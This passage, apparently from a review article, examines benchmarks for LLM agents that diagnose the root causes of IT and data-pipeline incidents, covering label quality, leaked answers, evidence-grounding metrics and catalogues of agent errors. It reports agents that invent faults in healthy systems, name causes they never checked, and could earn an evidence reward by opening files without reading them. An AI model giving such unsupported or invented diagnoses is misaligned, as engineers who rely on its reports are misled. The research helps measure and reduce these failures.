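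The researchers also rewrote the 72 false complaints in different styles. In one scenario, the original ticket reports that a gateway, the device that connects an office to the rest of the network, drops out at random. A version in the voice of a non-technical but certain user insists that the router port is failing. Tickets in this style scored 0.82, the same as the originals. Vague, apologetic tickets scored 0.68. Tickets in the voice of an unsure user who gave no addresses or device names scored lowest, at 0.50, and the agents reported a fault in 47% of finished runs on those tickets.

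Tseng and colleagues conclude that the user's confidence matters little compared with how much of a ticket the agent can check. Their comparisons only partly support this. When they made the vague tickets sound confident, the score rose by just four points. But when they removed the certainty from the confident tickets and kept the same addresses, it fell by 18 points, mostly because of Claude Code. This may be because the user no longer makes a definite accusation in the unsure version. An agent can test whether a particular port is failing and stop if the port is fine, but it has no such stopping point when the user writes that something must be wrong somewhere.

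In this benchmark, "nothing is wrong" is true by construction. An engineer handling a real complaint about random dropouts can't be so sure, because a gateway that works now may have failed an hour ago. In that case, the safest answer is that the agent found no fault when it looked.

*TraceBench* (Bendinelli, Dox and Holz, 2026) makes the same point with much simpler systems. It simulates a bouncing ball, a weight moving between two walls and a weight sliding on a slope. In some runs one property, such as gravity, changes partway through, and in others nothing changes. The agent is given noisy measurements and has to name the property that changed or answer that none did.

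With little noise, an agent based on GPT-5.5 labelled 93% of the runs correctly, compared with 19% expected from guessing. With four times the noise, it labelled 83% correctly. The other three agents did worse, and one scored about 30% at both noise levels. When the researchers removed the description of the physics and the names of the measurements, the GPT-5.5 agent's accuracy on the same noisy runs fell from 83% to 51%. This drop is consistent with the theorem that observations can support causal conclusions only when combined with causal assumptions.

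### Labels that the records cannot support

A correct label is of little use if the telemetry contains no evidence for it. *OpenRCA Isn't Root Cause Analysis*, an article by Traversal, which sells root cause analysis software, claims that OpenRCA has this problem. The label for one case from the bank is high memory use on a database server, Mysql02, at 14:57 on 4 March 2021. Traversal reports that the server's memory use was about 98% before, during and after that time, and concludes that nobody could identify the fault from the telemetry.

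Traversal has a commercial interest in the benchmark's flaws, but Xu and colleagues describe the same kind of case. They write that the memory metrics showed no clear anomaly for some memory faults at the bank. Their engineers accepted the labels for these faults because response times and service logs supported them. Xu and colleagues don't discuss Mysql02 individually, so their description makes Traversal's account plausible but doesn't confirm the figure.

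It also weakens Traversal's conclusion, since a flat memory graph doesn't rule out evidence elsewhere. But slow responses can have many causes besides memory. The engineers also knew the label when they looked for evidence to support it, which is much easier than starting from the telemetry alone. An agent that correctly reported no change in memory use on Mysql02 would lose the point.

Whether these failures were natural or injected affects how such a label might arise. Xu and colleagues call them real-world failures, while Gopal and Krishnan call them injected. Gopal and Krishnan audited 70 cases from the online market and found that the typical gap between one labelled fault and the next was 26.6 minutes, and the shortest was about three. A real shop would not fail that often with a clear cause recorded each time, so the market's faults were almost certainly injected. Traversal describes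 the bank's faults as injected too, though nobody seems to have published a similar audit of them. If someone injected a memory fault into a server that was already full, it may have had very little effect, like most of the memory faults that Fang and colleagues tried.

The audit partly supports the market's labels. In 69 of the 70 cases the blamed component had abnormal readings during the window, and in 65 it had them within a minute of the labelled start. But Gopal and Krishnan treat these counts as upper limits, because other components may have looked just as abnormal. Traversal describes a case from the bank in which 13 components had anomalies, and many of them had more than the labelled one.

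A better check is whether some other cause would have produced the same record. Bendinelli and colleagues can do this because they control the simulator. Before keeping a run in which a property changed, they look for three kinds of ambiguity:

- The change may have had no visible effect. For example, making the ball bouncier after its last bounce alters nothing.
- The record may not show that anything changed during the run. If the ball becomes bouncier before its first bounce, it behaves exactly like a ball that was always that bouncy.
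- A different change may look the same. Once the ball is lying still, its pressure on the ground depends on mass times gravity, so nobody can tell whether the mass or the gravity increased.

To catch the first two, they simulate the run again without the change, and once more with the new value from the start. They keep a case only if it differs from both reruns in some measurement by at least twice the expected noise. For the third, they rely on handwritten rules, since searching through all the alternatives would take too much computation. The filter makes an ambiguous label unlikely but can't rule it out.

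This is a practical case of the identifiability problem, and operators of real services cannot easily copy the solution. They could inject several rival faults into a test copy and compare the recordings, but each fault would require a full run. The filter also removes ambiguous cases, which matter in real incidents. Agents in TraceBench have no option to answer that the records are insufficient to identify the cause, and never need one. A benchmark that kept some of the ambiguous runs and gave credit for that answer could test whether an agent recognizes when it can't identify the cause.

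### One fault at a time

Fang and colleagues inject one fault, record it, and then reinstall everything. In TraceBench, at most one property changes. Limiting tests to a single change keeps the labels clear, but Cook and other safety researchers argue that serious failures come from several flaws acting together.

Some half-hour windows in OpenRCA contain two faults. In Gopal and Krishnan's audit, 26 of the 70 cases shared their window with another labelled fault. But these are separate failures that happened close together, and the agent learns from the question how many to look for. Nobody planted two faults that cause a failure only in combination.

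An experimenter could do that with four runs. Suppose the disk in the shop's copy can handle 120 megabytes a second, the backup writes 100, and the monthly report writes 60. She runs neither job, then the backup alone, then the report alone, and then both. Checkout slows only in the last run, so the label should list both jobs. If she had instead injected the backup while the report happened to be running, she would have labelled the case "backup" and marked an agent wrong for naming the report.

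Experimenters know which fault they added, but calling it the root cause is a convention, because even a single planted fault depends on conditions that the label leaves out. Suppose the researchers had not fixed the memory shortage in Train Ticket, and an injected delay had caused a failure only because of that shortage. The label would be the delay, because that is what the experimenters changed. An agent that named the shortage would get no credit, although a team running the site would probably rather fix the shortage.

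Planted cases also lack much of what distracts an investigator. Traversal points out that OpenRCA contains no deployments, configuration changes or switches that turn features on and off. An agent working on the checkout incident from such data would not have seen the 14:05 deployment, so it could not have made the same mistake. Its benchmark score therefore would not measure how prone it is to that mistake.

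### Hints and leaked answers

The AIOps Challenge data behind OpenRCA are public, and the labels have been for years. A language model released later may have seen both in training and could remember an answer that it seems to work out. Xu and colleagues planned to keep adding new cases partly for this reason. A higher score on the old cases isn't enough to separate memory from better diagnosis. Testing on newly injected faults makes this possible, because their answers aren't available for training until someone publishes them.

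Answers can also leak in a less obvious way, when the test data closely resembles the data a method learned from. Some of the older methods learn from part of a dataset before researchers test them on the rest. Fang and colleagues attribute the near-perfect results of Eadro, one of these methods, largely to strong similarities between the two parts.

Gopal and Krishnan ran a similar test with language models. The online market in OpenRCA exists as two separate installations with the same services and types of fault. They had a model study the correct answers for one installation and write rules for recognising each fault. With these rules, the share of fully solved cases on the other installation rose from 14.1% to 35.9%. When the model wrote rules from only the names of the faults and metrics, the share rose to 19.2%.

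No individual answer leaked, and a company might well want an agent that has learned from its past incidents. But the gain comes from learning how particular faults look on a particular system. RCAFlow also depends on such help. Without its library of procedures, its scores on the three systems fell from 34–47% to 10–16%.

The questions in OpenRCA also contain hints. The agent is given the half hour in which the fault occurred, the number of faults, and a complete list of possible components and reasons. A random guess at both component and reason has a 1 in 112 chance of being right for the bank system and a 1 in 840 chance for the market system. In a real incident there is no such list, and the true cause may be something nobody would have included.

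### From planted faults to an unplanned incident

A test score predicts performance on real incidents only to the extent that the test resembles them. *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (2026) reports that results on synthetic datasets often do not reflect results on real systems. It also notes that many studies inject only two or three types of fault into one or two systems.

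Even a method that works on one real installation can fail on another. In *Beyond Microservices*, Scheinert, Becker and colleagues (2026) tested 24 root cause methods designed for ordinary web services on a system that runs language models, injecting four kinds of fault. Methods that relied on traces, which record calls between services, largely failed, partly because a single service may do nearly all the work for a language model request. Methods that relied on metrics worked for some faults and not for others. Methods that combined several sources did best.

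An agent's benchmark score also depends on the mix of faults. Suppose an agent correctly explains 90% of crashes and 20% of network faults. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, it scores 55%. At a company where one incident in ten is a crash and the rest are network faults, it will be right 27% of the time. The company can correct for this if it knows its own mix and the benchmark reports accuracy for each type separately.

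No such correction exists for types of fault that nobody planted. If these make up 30% of a company's incidents and the agent finds the cause of 80% of the rest, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 56% to 86%. Fang and colleagues concede that their 25 fault types may not match those that occur in production. Injection tools tend to produce faults that are easy to switch on. A security scan that sets off an old bug, as in the case of Google's slow application, would be hard to think of in advance.

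How far to trust a single diagnosis depends on how many complaints are false alarms, as well as on how good the agent is. Suppose an agent names the right fault in 90% of real problems, names a wrong one in the other 10%, and, like SADE, invents a fault in 24% of healthy systems. About 88% of the faults it reports are correct if one complaint in ten is a false alarm, but only about 73% are correct if half are.

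Planted faults are most informative about a particular incident when they reproduce its rival explanations. In a copy of the shop, the engineers could run the new payment version without the backup ten times, then run the backup ten times with the new version installed but harmless. Suppose the agent blames the deployment in nine of the first ten runs and six of the second ten. Its original answer is then only 1.5 times as likely if the deployment was the cause as if the backup was. By Bayes' rule, an engineer who had thought the two equally likely should now put the deployment at 60%. If the agent had blamed the deployment in just one of the backup runs, the same answer would have justified 90%. These figures are rough with only ten runs of each kind, and they help only if somebody has already thought of the backup as a possible cause.

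## Tests of whether a correct diagnosis rests on evidence

An agent can name a planted fault without looking at any evidence for it. Suppose engineers start a heavy backup in their copy of the shop. One agent opens the disk metrics and the backup's log before it blames the backup. Another reads only the alert and blames the backup because backups often slow databases down. Both answers match the label, so a benchmark that scores only answers gives both agents full marks. But the second agent would probably have blamed the backup even if the monthly report had saturated the disk.

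A grounded diagnosis is a correct diagnosis whose supporting evidence the agent inspected. One way to enforce grounding is to require every link in a causal explanation to cite an artefact that somebody can open, such as a trace, a log line, a saved query or a code change. The agent's answer about the 14:05 deployment fails this requirement because the agent had opened nothing that showed a slow query in the new version. It had a record of the deployment and traces showing that checkout waited for the payment service.

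### Opened, cited, supporting and used

"The diagnosis is based on the disk metrics" can mean four different things, and each can be false while others are true.

| What may be true | How it could fail in the shop | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opened the artefact | It mentions disk metrics that it never requested | Search the trajectory for the request |
| The agent cited it | It read the disk metrics but left them out of its answer | Read the answer |
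| The artefact supports the claim | It cites the deployment record as proof of a slow query | Compare the claim with what the artefact contains |
| The conclusion depended on it | It would have blamed the backup whatever the metrics showed | Hide or change the artefact and run the agent again |

Software can do the first two checks reliably, and part of the third if somebody has written down what the artefact should show. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* attaches 661 checkpoints to the steps of its causal chains. Nearly all contain a numerical condition, for example on a service's average response time. The agent has to match the number and gets no credit for just mentioning the metric.

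A genuine observation can support a false claim. Wang and colleagues, who built the Cloud-OpsBench benchmark, describe how an agent can try to connect to a healthy service on the wrong port. The connection fails, and the agent may then report the failure as a symptom of the incident.

### The stale exchange rate

DataTrace, Kwok and colleagues' benchmark for data pipelines, measures what agents opened. It represents each pipeline as a graph whose nodes include tables, columns, tests, logs and incident reports. The edges record relations such as which view reads which table, and software extracts them from the database's catalogue and code. The researchers inject one fault, rerun the pipeline and record the symptom. Because they know which object they broke, software can follow the edges between that object and the symptom and list what an investigator should inspect. This list, the accepted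 evidence path, requires no labelling by hand.

Evidence recall, or ER, is the share of this path that the agent inspected:

ER = (objects on the accepted path that the agent inspected) / (all objects on the accepted path)

A correct answer counts as grounded if ER is at least 0.5 and as unsupported if ER is lower. Kwok and colleagues call an unsupported correct answer a lucky guess.

In the worked example, a dashboard shows $124 million instead of $127 million because of stale exchange rates. The rates come from one table, a payments table uses them to convert amounts into dollars, a revenue table adds up the payments, and the dashboard displays the total. The accepted path consists of the exchange-rate, payments and revenue tables.

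Two agents name the exchange-rate table as the cause. One inspects the rates and the payments and traces the dependencies, which gives it an ER of 1. The other reads only the dashboard figure and a build log, then guesses, and Kwok and colleagues give it an ER of 1/3. The 1/3 is slightly puzzling, because neither source it read is among the three tables on the path, so a strict count would give 0. Both scores are below the threshold, so the second agent's answer counts as unsupported.

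In the main test, seven commercial models each attempted 64 tasks twice. On average, they named the right cause in 48% of runs, with rates from 20% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An average of 18% of a model's correct answers were unsupported, and counting only supported answers lowers the average accuracy to 40%. The prompt included an instruction to base diagnoses on artefacts the model had inspected.

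The unsupported share ranged from 15% to 23% and did not fall steadily as models became more accurate. These estimates are imprecise because the tasks came from only 13 environments. When Kwok and colleagues allowed for differences between environments, the 95% interval for every model started at zero.

The 18% figure also depends on the threshold. In a larger collection of 20,026 runs, the share of correct answers counted as unsupported was 31% at a threshold of 0.3, 41% at 0.5 and 70% at 0.6. The ranking of fault types by how often they produced unsupported answers changed much less, so the measure is better for comparing fault types than for estimating how many diagnoses lack support.

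### Answers read off an error message

All 75 unsupported correct answers in the main test came from cases with an explicit failure, such as a failed build or test. The models also gave 105 correct answers about silent errors, in which a number was wrong but nothing failed, and all of those were supported. Kwok and colleagues use the stale exchange rate to explain lucky guesses, but it is a silent error, and their main test found no lucky guesses among such errors.

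The likely reason is that error messages reveal causes. If somebody renames a column, the next program that needs it fails with a message naming the missing column. In a pilot, GPT-5 found the right cause in every case of this type, but 92% of its runs were unsupported.

Kwok and colleagues tested this explanation by hiding the detailed logs and replacing the precise description of the symptom with a generic one. The share of GPT-5 mini's runs that ended in a correct but unsupported answer fell from 15% to zero, but its accuracy also fell, from 35% to 10%. Each condition had only 20 runs. In a separate test with GPT-5, hiding the logs but keeping the precise description barely changed accuracy, so the clue seems to be in that description.

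"Lucky guess" is a harsh name for this, because the error message is evidence and an experienced engineer would draw the same inference from it. But the engineer would then open the upstream table to confirm that the name had changed there. Many of the unsupported answers are probably reasonable inferences that the agent never confirmed.

Agents can also open the right artefact and miss its significance. In one small experiment, a pipeline had lost the check that blocked duplicate orders. GPT-4o mini inspected the relevant rule in all 30 of its runs, and the tool's output showed that the rule was not enforced and that one row currently violated it. The agent never named the rule as the cause and instead blamed tables further along the pipeline, where the inflated totals appeared.

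An agent may leave useful evidence unread simply because the prompt doesn't mention it. In another pilot, GPT-5 mini never read the incident reports that users had filed, although some contained strong clues. When the prompt pointed out the reports and required the agent to trace problems upstream, it read them in every run, and its accuracy rose from 46% to 71%. The prompt added both instructions at once, so the gain may not be due to the reports alone. Changing the prompt this way is still easy to try before concluding that an agent can't find the evidence.

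### Training agents to inspect the evidence

Kwok and colleagues also used evidence recall to train an open model, Qwen3-30B. The model attempted each training task 12 times. Software rewarded correct answers, giving more when the model had covered more of the accepted path. On about 500 held-out runs, the share of correct answers that were grounded rose from 83.7% to 94.6%, and accuracy rose from 29.2% to 36.7%.

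An increase in evidence recall is expected, since the reward included it. A model could in principle earn this reward by opening more files without reading them any better. A control experiment on renamed columns suggests that much of the improvement came from practice. Rewarding only correct answers cut the unsupported share from 62% to 29%, and adding the reward for evidence cut it to 21%.

Training the model to imitate stored investigations lowered its accuracy to 17%, and more than half of the remaining correct answers were unsupported. It is also unclear how far the improvement carries over to the main test. On that test, a version of Qwen3-30B trained by a related method got five of 128 runs right, the same number as before training. Four of the five were grounded, compared with two before training, but this change is too small to mean much.

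### Verified paths between services

In microservices, the evidence path runs through services instead of tables. *OpenRCA 2.0*, by Fang and colleagues, labels such paths for 500 failures. The labelling starts from the known injected fault and verifies its effects step by step towards the symptom. An engineer who labels a real incident has to work backwards from the symptom, which might have any of several causes.

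According to the dataset card for *OpenRCA-2.0-Lite v1* (OperationsPAI, 2026), a related set of 635 cases, each case contains a record of the injection, telemetry from before and after it, a graph of the resulting alarms and the verified chain. In one case, the injected fault overloads the processor of a hotel-booking site's search service, and alarms appear in search and in the site's front end. A single injection can show that the overload produced the alarms but not which route the effect took, so that part of the label has to come from the telemetry.

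*OpenRCA 2.0* reports that, averaged over 11 models, agents named at least one correct root-cause service in 76.0% of cases and connected that service to the symptom along a verified path in 61.5%. About 19% of the answers with a correct service therefore lacked a verified path. Lu and colleagues quote the two reported figures as percentages of agents, but the paper's abstract gives them as percentages of cases.

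The 76% figure comes from lenient scoring. When an answer had to contain exactly the right set of root causes, agents succeeded in only 20.7% of cases.

### Frozen incidents with several acceptable routes

Scoring an agent against an accepted path can penalize it for finding another good route. Kwok and colleagues reconstructed their 64 tasks and found seven in which an investigator could follow a shortest route from symptom to cause and still score below 0.5. Four of those seven had only one shortest route, but the accepted path also included objects connected to other symptoms. They don't know how many real answers this affected.

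Wang and colleagues tried to solve this problem in Cloud-OpsBench by accepting alternatives. They injected faults into two applications running on Kubernetes: a small shop called OnlineBoutique and the Train Ticket booking site. After confirming that a fault had taken effect, they ran 12 diagnostic tools on the live system with every relevant setting and saved the outputs. A case from the booking site has about 1,700 saved outputs on average. The agent chooses a tool and its settings, and gets the saved output. Every agent therefore investigates exactly the same incident, which isn't possible when each one gets a newly injected fault.

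The 754 cases each come with a list of facts that an investigation should establish, and a rule for combining them. In one case, the shop's currency service receives no requests because Kubernetes is looking for programs with a label that the currency programs don't have. The rule is:

M1 and (M4 or (M2 and M3))

M1 is the fact that Kubernetes finds no matching programs. M2 is the label it looks for, M3 is the labels the programs actually have, and M4 is a configuration file that shows both. An agent can read the file or look up the two labels separately, in either order. If it establishes only M1 and M2, it satisfies half of the part in brackets and all of the other part, so it scores 0.75. Wang and colleagues call the evidence closed only when the agent satisfies the whole rule.

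On Cloud-OpsBench, GPT-5 named the right component and type of fault in 68% of cases on each of the two applications. It lacked complete evidence for about 49% of these correct diagnoses on OnlineBoutique (33.1% of all cases) and 43% on Train Ticket (29.4% of all cases). Both shares are far above DataTrace's 18%, but Cloud-OpsBench requires complete evidence, while DataTrace accepts half.

In one run on a similar fault, an agent saw that Kubernetes was looking for programs labeled "shipping_service" and finding none. The agent correctly reported a mismatch, but it never checked the programs' actual label, which was "shippingservice". Kubernetes could have returned the same result if no healthy programs were running, and one more query would have shown which explanation was right.

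In another case, an agent correctly blamed a service's slowness on an artificial delay in its code. The code contained a three-second pause, but the agent had not opened it. It had seen only that response times had jumped from about 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds. The benchmark gives agents a list of possible fault types that includes "artificial delay", so such an answer is easier to reach than it would be in a real incident.

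Wang and colleagues checked whether their rules were too strict by reading 100 correct but unclosed investigations by three models. In 73, the agent had stopped at a revealing error message or event without checking its source. In 22, the evidence it had collected still fitted other faults. Only five had reached the cause by a valid route that the rules did not include. This suggests that unfair rules explain little of the gap, though the researchers were checking their own benchmark.

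Whether closure matters in practice depends on whether it goes along with being right. Wang and colleagues report how often GPT-5 and a much smaller model, Qwen3-14B, were right without closing the evidence and wrong despite closing it. Together with each model's overall accuracy, these figures give the share of correct diagnoses in each group:

| Model and application | Correct when the evidence was closed | Correct when it was not |
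|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, OnlineBoutique | 90% | 54% |
| GPT-5, Train Ticket | 96% | 49% |
| Qwen3-14B, OnlineBoutique | 60% | 20% |
| Qwen3-14B, Train Ticket | 54% | 6% |

An agent with complete evidence was much more likely to be right, though this may be partly because some faults are easier both to diagnose and to document. Closure can't be used as a warning sign when an incident's cause is unknown, because the rule lists the evidence for the true cause.

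The program an agent runs in also affects how much it checks. Wang and colleagues ran one model, GLM-5.1, in five different agent programs. On OnlineBoutique, two of the programs reached 84% accuracy, but one closed the evidence in 68% of cases and the other in 81%. A team that cares about evidence would have a reason to prefer the second program, but couldn't see this difference on a leaderboard that shows only accuracy.

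### Whether the agent used what it opened

Evidence recall and closure are both based on what an agent's tools returned. Neither shows that the agent would have answered differently if it had seen something else.

Kwok and colleagues tried to measure whether correct diagnoses rest on evidence in a pilot with one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, on 55 tasks. When a tool call first exposed an object on the accepted path, they replaced the tool's reply with a notice that access was restricted, then let the agent continue. Only two of the 17 diagnoses that had been correct and grounded changed, and none of the three unsupported ones did.

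The agent may have relied on the evidence even when hiding a record left its conclusion unchanged. It could have found the same information elsewhere, and a well-supported conclusion should survive the loss of one record. The two changes may not mean much, because an agent can give different answers to the same task on different days, and the pilot had no control in which the agent ran again with nothing hidden.

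Changing the evidence would be a better test than hiding it. If the disk metrics were changed to show an idle disk at 14:10, an agent that relied on them should stop blaming the backup. Kwok and colleagues suggest substituting misleading evidence like this, but they haven't reported results. They also planned to have three experts judge whether the inspected evidence was sufficient, but have so far tried the procedure only with simulated raters. Until somebody does this work, a high ER shows that an agent looked in the right places, but not that it reasoned from what it found there.

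### Incidents without a reference path

In a live incident nobody knows the true cause, so there is no accepted path and no way to calculate ER. Every link must still point to an artefact. For each link, the agent can include the exact query it ran, the period the query covered and the value it returned. Software can then use the trajectory to confirm that the agent ran the query, and can rerun the query to compare the results.

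*EviRCA* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that could make this easier. Ordinary code first scans the telemetry and writes an "evidence card" for each component that has an anomaly in some resource. The card lists when the anomaly began, which metrics show it and some possible reasons. The language model works from the cards and a few read-only tools, and never handles the raw telemetry, so it has fewer chances to invent a measurement.

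The code also detects metrics that are always close to their maximum, for which no alarm threshold would work. For these, it checks for other signs of trouble, such as a burst of log messages about freeing memory. This might help with servers like Mysql02 in the OpenRCA data, whose memory was reportedly almost full throughout.

EviRCA solved 40.6% of the OpenRCA cases with one model and 43.9% with another, compared with at most 15.2% for earlier agents using the same models. Tying a diagnosis to real measurements makes it easier to check, but more than half of EviRCA's answers were still wrong. According to its developers, the main difficulty was judging evidence that the code had already found.

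A company could also borrow part of DataTrace's method. If it knows which services or tables depend on which, software can trace the route from the cause the agent named to the symptom and list the objects on that route that the agent never opened. This would expose gaps in the agent's explanation but wouldn't show that the explanation is true, because a wrong cause usually has a route to the symptom too. In the shop example, the route from payment to checkout exists whether or not the new version was at fault.

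If the new version had contained a slow query that rarely ran, the agent could have cited a genuine artefact for every step in its explanation, and the deployment would still not have caused the slowdown.

*Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) acknowledges the same limit in a method for debugging programs. The method compares passing and failing tests and builds a chain of observations that distinguish them. It verifies each observation but not that one caused the next, so the paper describes the chain as evidence for a repair agent to act on rather than proof.

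A stricter version of the requirement would be to provide an artefact that should look different under rival explanations. For the shop, this could be a record of which process was using the disk at 14:10. Most of the disk use should come from the database's own work if the new version's query was responsible, and from the backup if the backup was. This test only works if somebody has thought of the backup and the shop keeps such a record.

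Claims that something did not happen also need artefacts. "No other service was affected" should point to a search, with the services and period it covered. Otherwise an agent may mistake missing data for evidence that nothing went wrong. Wang and colleagues saw this in Cloud-OpsBench, where agents sometimes treated a failed component's missing logs as meaningless, although their absence was a sign of the failure.

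## Error patterns in recorded investigations

After a test with a planted fault, researchers know the true cause and have a full record of the agent's investigation. They can read the record to find the mistakes that led to a wrong diagnosis and see whether the same mistakes recur. A list of common mistakes could help in a live incident, where nobody knows the cause but an engineer can still read the agent's record.

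Lu and colleagues collected 5,000 trajectories by running ten agent configurations on the same 500 failures from RCABench. A configuration is a language model plus an agent framework, the program that gives the model its instructions and tools and controls how it proceeds. They ran nine frameworks with Qwen3.5-Plus and one of the nine, ThinkDepth.ai, again with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Scoring the path

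For each failure, an annotator drew the true propagation path from the injection record, the telemetry and a map of which service calls which. Two reviewers then accepted or rejected each path. They agreed on 97.4% of the paths, but each accepted nearly 97% of them, so they would have agreed about 94% of the time by chance.

At the end of each run, the agent had to report its own path. Lu and colleagues compared the two paths using these scores:

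- Node F1 = 2 × (services in both paths) / (services in the agent's path + services in the true path)
- Edge F1 = 2 × (links in both paths) / (links in the agent's path + links in the true path)

Each score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the paths share nothing. Suppose the true path in the shop runs from the database to payment to checkout. An agent might list all three services but draw links from the database to checkout and from payment to checkout. Its Node F1 is 1, but its Edge F1 is 0.5, because one of its two links is wrong and it missed one of the two true links.

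These scores don't test whether the agent found the cause. The agent that wrongly blamed the new payment version gave one link, from payment to checkout, and would still get a Node F1 of 0.8 and an Edge F1 of 0.67.

The table shows six of the ten configurations. mABC and OpenRCA's agent were designed for root cause analysis, and the other frameworks for general research or coding.

| Framework and model | Named the right service | Node F1 when right | Edge F1 when right | Edge F1 when wrong |
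|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkDepth.ai, Sonnet | 90.0% | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Claude Code, Qwen | 79.6% | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| ThinkDepth.ai, Qwen | 79.2% | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| TaskWeaver, Qwen | 65.2% | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| OpenRCA's agent, Qwen | 46.6% | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| mABC, Qwen | 42.6% | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

No configuration had an Edge F1 above 0.67 on the cases where it named the right service. Switching ThinkDepth.ai from Qwen to Sonnet raised its accuracy by 10.8 percentage points but barely changed this score. An engineer with good reason to trust such an agent about where the fault lay should still check its account of how the fault spread.

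Most agents were less accurate when the path from the fault to the symptom was longer. ThinkDepth.ai with Qwen named the right service in 85.5% of cases where the fault was two links from the symptom, and in 57.1% where it was five links away. With Sonnet, the figures were 88.2% and 85.7%. Judging by the percentages, probably only 21 cases had five links, so the size of this difference is uncertain.

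### Three families of error

Two of the researchers read all 154 failed runs of ThinkDepth.ai, 50 with Sonnet and 104 with Qwen, to find out why agents blamed the wrong service. They compared each investigation with the evidence they would expect for the true fault and labelled the errors. Working separately, they gave identical labels to 144 of the runs, though they had developed the labels together.

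Some errors occur because the agent never gathered the relevant evidence. In one run, the agent reached the faulty service but didn't read its metrics, then went back to the symptom and blamed the affected service. Agents also skipped comparisons with a healthy period, which can lead them to blame a service for errors it produces every day. Others claimed that one service had affected another without testing the link, or didn't check whether the supposed cause came before the symptom.

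In other cases, the agent had the evidence but misread it. An agent may assume a crashed service is healthy because it produces no error messages. It may also blame whichever service looks worst, as with the shop's payment service, or confuse the service making a call with the one receiving it. Checkout's trace includes the time it spends waiting for payment, so an agent that misunderstands the trace could blame checkout for payment's delay.

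In the remaining family of errors, an agent's reasoning overrides the evidence. The agent may keep its early hypothesis after finding evidence against it, or invent a cause. The invention label applies when an agent reports a state outside the list it was told to use.

| Error | Sonnet, 50 failed runs | Qwen, 104 failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| No comparison with a healthy period | 26% | 52% |
| Claimed link between services not tested | 54% | 68% |
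| Order of cause and symptom not checked | 4% | 9% |
| Silence or missing data taken for health | 30% | 44% |
| Loudest anomaly taken for the cause | 42% | 33% |
| Caller and callee confused | 86% | 62% |
| Early hypothesis kept despite contrary evidence | 28% | 35% |
| Cause invented | 82% | 20% |

These percentages describe failed runs only, and Sonnet failed about half as often as Qwen. Confusing caller and callee makes up a larger share of Sonnet's failures, but it occurred in fewer runs, 43 compared with 64 for Qwen. Invented causes occurred in more Sonnet runs, 41 compared with 21 for Qwen. Some of these may be less serious than the name suggests, since an agent could describe a real fault in words that weren't on the list.

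Lu and colleagues conclude that Qwen fails mostly by leaving evidence unread and Sonnet by misreading it. The way the two models searched supports this, since Sonnet checked the resources of a specific service or machine, such as its memory, in 83% of all its runs and Qwen in 17%.

### Checks built from the errors

Lu and colleagues turned their list of errors into DiagGuard, a set of prompts and tools that can be added to an existing agent and that work without using the true cause. Before the agent's first query, DiagGuard gives it a profile of the available data, so that it is less likely to overlook a whole category. It also gives the agent a list of checks for the investigation. When the agent drafts an answer, DiagGuard makes it reconcile that answer with the evidence it has gathered.

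In one incident, a disk fault planted on a storage machine showed up only as slow requests elsewhere. Without DiagGuard, the agent never examined the storage machines and blamed an advertising service that was always noisy. With DiagGuard, it examined the storage machines and found the fault.

Accuracy rose in all 14 configurations tested, by between 3.5 and 35.1 percentage points. Twelve of them used the same 57 cases, where the smallest gain was two more correct answers. mABC with the model Doubao gained the most, from a starting accuracy of only 3.5%. The most precise estimate comes from five repeated runs on 400 other incidents, where ThinkDepth.ai with Doubao improved from 43.5% to 52.5%.

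Longer work alone probably doesn't explain DiagGuard's gain. DiagGuard nearly doubled the number of tokens the agent used in that test, but a version with only the checks and no data profile used even more tokens and gained less than half as much. Lu and colleagues didn't compare DiagGuard with a general instruction to be careful, so it's unclear how much of the gain depends on their particular list.

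With DiagGuard, the share of runs with an untested link also fell, from 57.3% to 44.7% across the 12 configurations that shared the 57 cases. Agents confused caller and callee in 11.8% of runs without DiagGuard and 13.6% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. It seems to be easier to make an agent look at more data than to make it read the data correctly.

### Two other lists of errors

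Kim, Park and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?* (2026). They ran five models on all 335 OpenRCA questions, for a total of 1,675 runs. All five used OpenRCA's framework, in which a "controller" decides what to investigate and an "executor" writes and runs the code. Claude Code labelled the runs by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent had mistaken a symptom for the cause, and the researchers say they verified every label.

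They found 12 kinds of pitfall. The most common was misinterpreting data, in 71.2% of runs, followed by failing to examine relevant components or metrics (63.9%) and mistaking a symptom for the cause (39.9%). These percentages include successful runs, unlike those for Sonnet and Qwen, but few runs succeeded. The best model answered only 12.5% of the questions fully correctly.

Kim and colleagues then tried warning the agent about these pitfalls, using Claude Sonnet 4 on 70 of the questions about the bank. The agent acknowledged the warnings but still misread the data. When another prompt made it state a hypothesis for each type of metric, the agent explored more widely but didn't become meaningfully more accurate.

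This appears to conflict with DiagGuard's success. One possible reason is that the controller in OpenRCA's framework receives only the executor's summary of the results, so it can't check the data even when warned. When the researchers gave it the code and full output, communication errors fell by up to 15 percentage points. Fully correct answers also became more common, but the numbers were tiny, with GPT-5 mini, for example, going from none to two out of 41.

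Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, removed much of this machinery to study models' reasoning more directly. They gave six open models a list of alerts, a map of the system and, in most setups, a few simple tools for exploring it. Each model had to propose three possible causes. The experiment had 48,000 runs, and GPT-5 labelled 3,073 of them using a list of 16 reasoning failures.

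*LLM reasoning failures in cloud root cause analysis*, a University of Waterloo team's summary of its own work, lists invented evidence and insufficient evidence as the most common failures. In one of the team's examples, the model blames memory problems that began at 12:15 on a background save that, according to a log, began at 12:20. In another, a service logs that an error occurred further downstream, and the model blames the service that wrote the message.

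The three lists use different names but overlap considerably:

| Error | Lu and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Riddell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant evidence left unread | Resources, baseline or link not checked | Incomplete exploration | Arbitrary choice of evidence |
| Data misread | Silence taken for health; caller and callee confused | Data misinterpreted | Metric misread |
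| Symptom taken for the cause | Loudest anomaly blamed | First anomaly blamed | Service that reported the symptom blamed |
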